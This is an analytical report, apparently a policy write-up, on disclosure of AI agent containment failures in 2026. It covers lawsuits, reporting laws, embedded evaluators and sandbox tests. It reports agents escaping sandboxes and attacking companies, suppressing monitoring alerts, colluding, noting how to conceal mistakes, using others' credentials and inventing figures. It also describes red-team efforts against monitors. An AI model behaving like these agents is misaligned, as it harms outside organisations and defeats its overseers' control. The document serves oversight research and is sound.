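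Developers have a stronger case for protecting training details, since they compete on training methods. But without those details, outsiders can't test whether training made an agent persistent. A reviewer could read the details inside the company and publish the answer to a narrow question, such as whether training had rewarded agents for probing outside systems. OpenAI has already disclosed this about one of its training runs without revealing how to repeat the run.

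### Security and the names of victims

A transcript of a successful attack can also serve as instructions for repeating it. This gives developers a strong reason to withhold software flaws, credentials and network destinations, but the reason weakens with time. The owner of a stolen key can cancel it within hours, and after that there is little reason to hide what kind of place the agent found it in or what the key gave access to.

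Flaws take longer to fix, and the software industry has a routine for disclosing them. The finder tells the maintainer privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. In IT Brew, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti suggests public notices of software flaws as a decent model for disclosing agent incidents. He adds that developers may need to contact the software's users before they tell the public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in other organisations' software, allows the company in certain circumstances to inform public cybersecurity bodies without the maker's agreement. OpenAI can therefore still tell somebody outside the company about a flaw that is too dangerous to publish.

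Affected organisations may also ask developers not to name them, because publicity could alarm their customers or attract other attackers. METR left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts, because those terms named services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. OpenAI's conference presentation on the attack called the service where agents had stored shared files "organization 1".

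Labels such as "organization 1" work within one document, but another developer's "organization 1" could be a different company, so researchers can't tell whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed an attack on the same victim. A neutral body could hold the real names and assign each organisation a single code for every developer to use. Publishing a hash of each web address (a string computed from the address) would be less safe, because anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

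### Personal data and customer contracts

Prompts, tool results and uploaded files can contain personal data. In Anthropic's January incident, the agent read one person's private information on a stranger's machine. If the transcript includes what the agent read, publishing it would expose that person a second time. Transcripts from commercial use may also contain a customer's source code or patient records, and the customer's contract may forbid the developer from sharing them.

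Privacy is the best reason for withholding records of customers' work. It rarely justifies withholding a test prompt, because a tester's instructions for a benchmark such as ExploitGym don't normally contain personal data. The developer can remove any data the agent took from outsiders and still publish the operator's instructions.

Redaction does less damage if it preserves the structure of the records. If "Person 3" replaces the same name throughout, researchers can still see that the agent looked up one person twice. A note such as "214 customer records" shows the scale of a breach without revealing its contents. But automatic redaction misses some details. If software finds 99.5% of the 10,000 personal details in a set of transcripts, 50 remain. It is therefore safer to share redacted transcripts with approved researchers than to publish them online. Developers can more easily solve the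 contractual problem in advance, by including a clause that permits confidential review after an incident. For existing contracts, they would have to ask the customer for permission, and the customer may well want to know what the agent did.

### Legal exposure

A detailed record can show when an alarm went off, who saw it and what they decided. Investigators need these details to judge whether monitoring works, but lawyers could also use them to try to prove that a company knew about a danger.

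On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue over the agents' cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about how safely it tested them. It also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications".

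OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called the company's work since the attack extensive and transparent, citing its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on the claims.

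The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is almost certainly not a count of agents, because about 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack alone. Without a definition of "lost control", the figure can't be compared with the "tens of thousands" of incidents Axios reported, which included failed attempts.

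The two sides' accounts of the discovery also differ. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, the discovery began with an alert about its own systems, and the two companies then compared findings. Dated alerts and messages from the responders would settle the question, but a company in litigation has reason to be careful about sharing them.

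Voluntary disclosures can also be used as evidence. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may make other developers less willing to disclose similar failures.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants court orders that would change how the company works.

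Federal investigators also want records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

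The FTC has declined to say more, so the only account of its demands comes from an unnamed source. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC, like California, may compare what the companies promised with what they did. The source also expected the FTC to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. If a developer shares records with an outside evaluator, regulators might therefore obtain the evaluator's copy.

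Several states are making their own inquiries. Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Legal exposure explains why public accounts give little detail, but it's a weaker reason for keeping records from investigators. Many of those records can be subpoenaed, and California's allegation of obstruction shows that withholding them is also risky. A developer could separate the agents' transcripts from its staff's messages, since researchers who study why agents cross boundaries mainly need the transcripts. Some aviation schemes protect people who report their own mistakes from penalties. A similar rule for developers would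 make frank reports less risky, but if it also kept those reports out of court, people harmed by an agent could lose evidence they need.

### The developer that looks hardest

Suppose two developers each had 100 containment failures last year. One searches its logs thoroughly, finds 80 and publishes them all, while the other finds and publishes only ten. Anyone comparing the totals would conclude that the second developer was eight times safer. California's figure of 80 could mislead readers in the same way, because a company that had hardly searched its records would have had fewer cases to disclose.

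The remedy is to publish, along with the count, how many runs the search covered, what severity threshold it used and what share of planted cases it found. If the first developer's search found 80% of planted cases and the second's found 10%, both results would imply about 100 failures. The second developer would then gain nothing by searching badly, although it might still prefer not to publish the 10%.

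Developers also choose which findings to disclose. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to announce it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Even if both points are true, researchers need to count repeated behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository.

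Investigators also have incentives. In the clearest example, METR admitted that concern about future cooperation affected its Hugging Face report. OpenAI's comments on the draft went beyond redactions, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Readers can't spot such changes in the published report, as they sometimes can with redactions. They therefore can't tell how the report would have read without METR's concern about future cooperation, though nothing published suggests that METR got a finding wrong to please OpenAI.

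An investigator could reduce this problem by publishing a list of the changes the developer requested, or by giving the first draft to a third party. A guaranteed right of access would help more, because the investigator would no longer depend on the developer to invite them back.

### Size and research hazards

A transcript of 5 million tokens contains roughly 3.75 million words, which would take one person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 160 years of full-time work, so redacting them by hand is impractical.

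AI models make redaction affordable for a serious incident. METR used roughly $300 of credits per transcript, and carefully redacting one might cost about the same. At that price, redacting 300,000 routine runs would cost $90 million, although most would be shorter and cheaper. The volume of records is therefore a fair reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to withhold the records of a known attack.

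Outsiders would have trouble analyzing the transcripts even if they had them. OpenAI's cyber classifiers initially interfered with METR's analysis, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. METR could continue only after OpenAI gave it a model without those classifiers. Researchers with ordinary accounts might have the same trouble and no way around it.

Published transcripts can also spoil tests. Later agents would learn far more from a full transcript than those in the Hugging Face attack learned from the ExploitGym paper, including which shortcuts had worked. If developers collected the transcript from the web as training data, their models could learn the answers before taking the test. The models could plausibly also learn to imitate the agents' behaviour, though that is harder to establish. METR similarly worried that reading about agents that colluded might have made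 its AI analysts more likely to think of colluding.

These hazards are a strong reason to restrict transcripts of tests that are still in use. Once a test is retired, most of the hazards disappear, but the risk of imitation remains. Approved researchers could read the transcripts behind a login, and each transcript could carry a "canary", a unique string that lets developers filter it out of their training data. A canary only works if developers look for it, and nobody can withdraw a transcript once others have copied it.

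### What each remedy loses

| Remedy | Obstacles it helps with | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Unpatched flaws, tests still in use | Up-to-date counts, and outside logs that expire during the wait |
| Structured summary | Trade secrets, privacy, size | Anything the form doesn't ask about |
| Redaction with a stated reason | Trade secrets, privacy, victims' names | The removed text, and exact replays |
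| Synthetic reconstruction | Privacy, security, victims' names | Details its makers thought unimportant |
| Query run inside the developer's systems | Trade secrets, privacy, size | A view of the cases behind each total |
| On-site reading | Trade secrets, security, privacy | Checks by anyone who was not admitted |

These measures do little to reduce developers' legal exposure or their incentive to search less for failures, because both come from what the records contain, regardless of how developers release them.

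A delay in disclosure needs an end date. OpenAI announced its timetable on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. Most serious containment failures would probably be complex, so the newest disclosures will tend to make the agents' behaviour look milder than it is. OpenAI could correct for this by immediately publishing a short notice for each delayed case, with the date, the model, the reason for the delay and a review date.

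OpenAI released six structured reports with the framework and warned that they were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Summaries also give readers only one interpretation of events. METR read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and questioned OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives. If OpenAI had released only a summary, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt that explanation.

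Readers can assess redactions more easily when they know what kind of information is missing and why, which METR's report explains in places. But even a small cut can make a replay unreliable. In Anthropic's reruns, a single banner forbidding access made Opus 4.7 far less likely to act against its target, so redacting such a banner could make the model more likely to do so. The developer should therefore replay both the original and redacted records and publish how often the model acts against its target in each.

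The same check would work for a synthetic reconstruction, in which the developer keeps the order of events but replaces every company, account and file with an invented one. If the rates matched, that would show that the reconstruction preserves what mattered to that model in that situation. The reconstruction would still be unsuitable for finding new causes, because its makers can only include the features they noticed. The model may also recognise that the companies are fake, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident.

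A researcher can write a query for the developer to run on the full records, so that the developer shares only the answer. METR did something similar with about 18.8 million entries that were stored alongside the agents' messages but were not in its dataset. It examined them with the help of an OpenAI researcher and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate communication.

Totals can still reveal confidential information. If a researcher asks how many runs contacted a particular company and the answer is one, that count identifies the company as a target. Statistical agencies often suppress small counts for this reason, but containment failures are rare, so the same rule could hide most of the results. Suppressing counts below ten would have hidden all seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents. It might be better to give the exact counts to a few approved researchers and publish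 only ranges.

On-site reading preserves the most detail. METR, for example, could read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to material such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But findings from on-site reading rest on the judgement of a few people. A team that doubts METR's account of the agents' motives can't check the transcripts unless OpenAI lets it in too. To make a second reading possible, the developer would have to preserve the exact dataset, the first team's searches and the instructions that team gave its own AI agents.

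## Which rules and agreements give outsiders access?

Outside researchers could read the Hugging Face transcripts only because OpenAI invited them. Laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report some AI incidents, but the reports go to officials. Most containment failures disclosed in 2026 probably also fall below the legal thresholds. Researchers therefore depend on what developers publish voluntarily and on agreements a few evaluators have negotiated.

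### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The exact deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

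| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Largely the same as California's |
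| Deadline | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the type of incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
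| Required content | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| What researchers see | No routine publication | An annual summary, anonymised and aggregated | An annual report by the office |

An EU report would be by far the most useful of these to an investigator. Its root cause analysis has to cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Companies that sign the Code also agree to update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years. This commitment doesn't cover transcripts in which nobody has noticed an incident yet.

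A report filed under California's SB 53 could be a few sentences long, and the law exempts it from public records requests. An anonymised annual total would also be hard to match with incidents that are already public.

The AI Office has the strongest right of access in these laws. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and demand access to the model, including its source code. An outside researcher could therefore see the evidence if appointed as one of these experts, but can't apply for it independently.

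### A test failure that hurts nobody

California's SB 53 would probably not require a report if an agent in an internal test left its sandbox and read a few files on a stranger's server without causing serious harm. Three of the law's four reporting triggers require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

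The Hugging Face attack may not meet the fourth trigger. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls, but METR found that they seldom discussed hiding from people, so a developer could argue that there was little deception. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. That seems closer to meeting the trigger, though whether it meets the risk condition could still be disputed.

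The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is more demanding about attacks: a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed this out after OpenAI claimed that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The article is right that a standard exists for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has a point about misbehaviour that causes no serious harm, which the Code does not require anyone to report.

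Even a serious test failure may fall outside EU law, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If all of them had run on OpenAI's unreleased research model, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials, and an accidental escape hardly fits.

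These laws barely mention near misses. The Code calls for data on them only as part of a report on a serious incident to which they may be connected.

### What Washington expects

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it may have had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced a set of outside assessments in November.

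The White House followed the accord in October with a statement on notifying affected parties. A statement can pressure a developer but doesn't create a legal duty. Every US state has a law on notifying residents of data breaches, but the main duty generally falls on the organisation that holds the data. After a containment failure, that organisation may not know about the breach until the developer tells it.

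A notification deadline would shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. In the case of the false murder tip, Anthropic took 72 days to discover what Claude had done and another nine to tell the Philadelphia police. If a rule had required notification within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81. Better log searches would have saved far more time by shortening the 72 days before discovery.

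### OpenAI's voluntary reports

OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because it had consequences for another company. OpenAI saw the takeover of a German wiki as more like a research finding, according to The Next Web, and had no routine for publishing such findings. It announced a routine on 16 September, within about two weeks of the first press reports on the wiki.

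*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's process for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected incident. Safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs before disclosure. Employees who are overruled when they think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but it has not promised to always do so, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

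The first six reports show what this process produces.

| Behaviour | How often | Effect outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra-family model wrote itself instructions to ignore developer messages | 27 summaries | None described |
| GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes during training | "Many" times | None described |
| A model used exposed credentials without permission, then invented earnings figures | One case described | Use of somebody else's credentials |
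| Models uploaded files to public websites to obtain a citation or an image search | Accounts differ | Files on public websites |
| Agents in separate training runs exchanged messages through the package server | No figure | None described |
| Agents told to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites | No figure | Files on public websites |

Three of the six (the credentials and the two kinds of upload) would probably count as containment failures. The other three are still useful to containment researchers. For example, if a model's notes to itself include instructions to hide mistakes, researchers have reason to be careful with its later reasoning.

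The reports describe what the model did and sometimes include extracts from its reasoning, the model's name and the date of the earliest known case. They give much less information about how often the behaviour occurred. Fried and Sabin report that the uploads for citations and image searches happened twice, in October and January. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, writes that the behaviour had happened multiple times and that OpenAI had not specified how often. Standard fields for the number of cases found and the number of runs searched would have prevented the confusion. Readers can't calculate a rate even from the exact figure of 27 summaries without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked.

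On 18 November, OpenAI reported the agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email. The agent wrote them after a context reset, when it had lost some of the material it was working from. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the behaviour comes from training meant to help models resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads). None of the three reporting laws would have required this report, because the agent never ran the scripts.

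Under its framework, OpenAI can therefore disclose near misses that the law lets it keep private. But Forlini notes that OpenAI remains free to conceal cases, and the company also chooses which extracts to publish. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) quotes the company's argument that decisions about AI should draw on evidence outsiders "can examine for themselves". A short report with selected quotations gives outsiders some evidence, but not enough to test OpenAI's explanation.

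### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity.

| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
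| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion during training, testing and internal use, and examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the access they will have: relevant code, datasets, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the right to question intermediate versions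 of models. This access lets Apollo investigate whether training rewards bad behaviour, which METR could not do in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. A similar rule applies to publication. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and let Apollo explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. This is a real improvement on a silent veto, but Apollo could still end up publishing an alarming conclusion with most of its evidence missing.

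Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish that it refused. Employees who are not on the approved list may approach the assessors, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee not on the list would therefore be unable to discuss a missing log with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI knowing.

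That may matter more than usual at OpenAI, which had recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

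Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest. These procedures make the arrangement fairer, but an assessor that loses a dispute can't compel OpenAI to produce a record.

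The scope is a bigger problem for containment research. METR had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed work is narrower. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and sample model versions, transcripts and monitoring records. It might find containment failures there, but it won't learn how common they are elsewhere in the company. None of the four agreements is mainly about past containment failures or sandbox settings.

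Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, the shortest of those with a stated length. The on-site work is meant to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

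### METR at Anthropic

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report from this investigation. A separate METR investigation at Anthropic has already produced results, which give an idea of what deep access can and can't achieve.

In that investigation, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* METR's central estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR used internal measurements and interviews that no outsider could have obtained otherwise.

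Readers can't check much of METR's evidence. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, gives the terms for publication. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to describe how the redactions affected the report, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

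An inquiry into containment failures on the same terms would produce more public evidence if the terms separated information that could help a rival, such as figures on training efficiency, from information that would not, such as the number of runs with an open internet connection. A developer could agree in advance never to redact that number.

A review of a written report needs far less access. On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, using only the written report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR criticized the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewers with only the report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't find incidents that the developer missed. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts overlooked the January incident, and even a careful reader of a report based on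 that search would have had no way to notice the omission.

Narrow access can also work well if the question is narrow. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results. Neither test produced a failure rate, but both developers learned that their monitors could miss things, which affects how much to trust their incident counts.

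### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. Transluce may accept payment if it discloses this, but had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025, it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

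These ties are worth publishing, but they may matter less than evaluators' need for the developer's future cooperation, as METR's unpaid inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed.

### How aviation separates reports from investigations

Critics of METR's first inquiry wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation. American aviation has two separate systems, one for near misses and one for accidents.

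A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA can't use a report to punish the pilot who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it normally waives the penalty as long as the pilot filed within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

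When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates an accident, it can take possession of the wreckage and flight recorders and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, but the Board decides the probable cause. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The law bars the Board from releasing cockpit audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. A similar rule would suit AI agents' transcripts, since an investigator, rather than the developer, would decide which passages the public needs.

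No organization plays NASA's role for AI. OpenAI's own staff decide which near misses it publishes, and California's reports go to the state, whose Attorney General enforces the law. Developers who disclose voluntarily have no immunity, and an AI scheme would have to decide who should receive it. Immunity for an engineer who left a filter off would be a small concession, comparable to immunity for a pilot, but extending it to the engineer's employer would be a much larger one and could weaken the company's incentive to check the filter.

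Investigators of AI incidents also lack the Board's powers and any equivalent of flight recorders. Airliners must carry recorders that meet a common standard and are built to survive a crash, but AI developers choose what their agents' logs contain and how long to keep them. Even an investigator with a subpoena might therefore find that the relevant logs had been deleted.

A near-miss reporting scheme would not by itself produce failure rates. NASA warns that its counts of reports don't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others. Researchers can calculate aviation accident rates because airlines separately report how many flights they operate and how many hours they fly. To calculate failure rates for AI agents, they would need developers to publish the same kind of figures for their agents' runs.

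## How would better evidence change the priorities of safety work?

A failure rate is useful only if someone would act differently after learning it. Developers can reduce containment failures mainly through stronger sandboxes, better model training, monitoring and response, better-designed tests, and slower development. These approaches compete for the same engineers and computing time. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026, its product teams paused most new features.

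For each priority, the table names one finding that should raise its rank and one that should lower it.

| Priority | Should rank higher if | Should rank lower if |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Most harm began with an open connection or a single weak barrier | Each new model soon gets through sandboxes with several barriers |
| Better training | Models behave very differently in the same sandbox, or continue after learning that a target is real | Correct information about the target stops nearly every model |
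| Monitoring and response | Warning signs appear hours before the harm | The harm takes minutes, or staff already had warnings and ignored them |
| Better-designed tests | Failures cluster in impossible tasks and vague prompts | Failures are as common in ordinary work with solvable tasks |
| Slower development | Models improve faster than developers can find and fix faults | Failures keep falling as models become more capable |

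Most of these cells already contain some evidence, so people who have read the same incident reports can still rank the work differently.

### Can sandboxes keep up?

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants a new science and uniformly enforced minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

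The events of early July support Cotra's prediction. After OpenAI repaired its package server, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw within about a day of evaluations resuming. But that was a hurried repair to one barrier, and a sandbox with several is harder to escape. If two barriers each stop 99% of attempts and their flaws are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If one stolen password opens both, the figure is closer to one in 100. A record of how often each new model escapes a layered sandbox in supervised tests would be the best evidence for or against her prediction.

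Her argument also assumes that agents' motives stay the same, and they may be changing. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used credentials or files placed outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

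In July, by contrast, Anthropic gave three main reasons for treating its incidents mostly as operational failures: the connection was already open, the models had been told in their prompts that it did not exist, and the newest model stopped when it recognised a real target. Most of the fixes it planned were also operational, such as continuous monitoring and stricter checks on vendors. By the end of August, it described the incidents as a failure of operational security plus two alignment issues. In September, its replay experiments led it to take the models' behaviour even more seriously.

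Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments would have prevented all four incidents, but it is also concerned that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". These views are compatible because either a working barrier or a more careful model could have stopped the same attack.

Anthropic could less easily blame the sandbox for what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which rules out a misconfigured connection as the explanation. Enabling access is no longer AISI's standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

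The Next Web interprets the wider pattern as a problem of badly controlled test environments rather than escaping models. That interpretation fits the incidents in Irregular's environment well but fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because those agents defeated working controls.

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and found evidence of both in its own records. During training, for example, an agent copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same over one training run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

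### Better instructions or a better model?

Tests can compare priorities more directly than incidents can. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Siren, a set of tests in which Anthropic put six models in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and gave them routine maintenance tasks. Some tasks were impossible to finish from inside. The newest models clearly misused outside credentials or files in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. (Help Net Security's figures are higher, apparently because they include any use of outside material.)

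When researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the prompt, models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. This strongly supports designing better tests, since adding rules to a prompt takes almost no effort. But the choice of model still made a difference of ten times or more. Even with the rules, Mythos 5 left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios, while the newest models did so in about 2% or fewer.

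Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting a weakness to the people who run the sandbox, which cut crossings by 7 to 33 percentage points. An agent with a legitimate way to report a problem has less reason to look for a way around it, and those people learn about the weakness.

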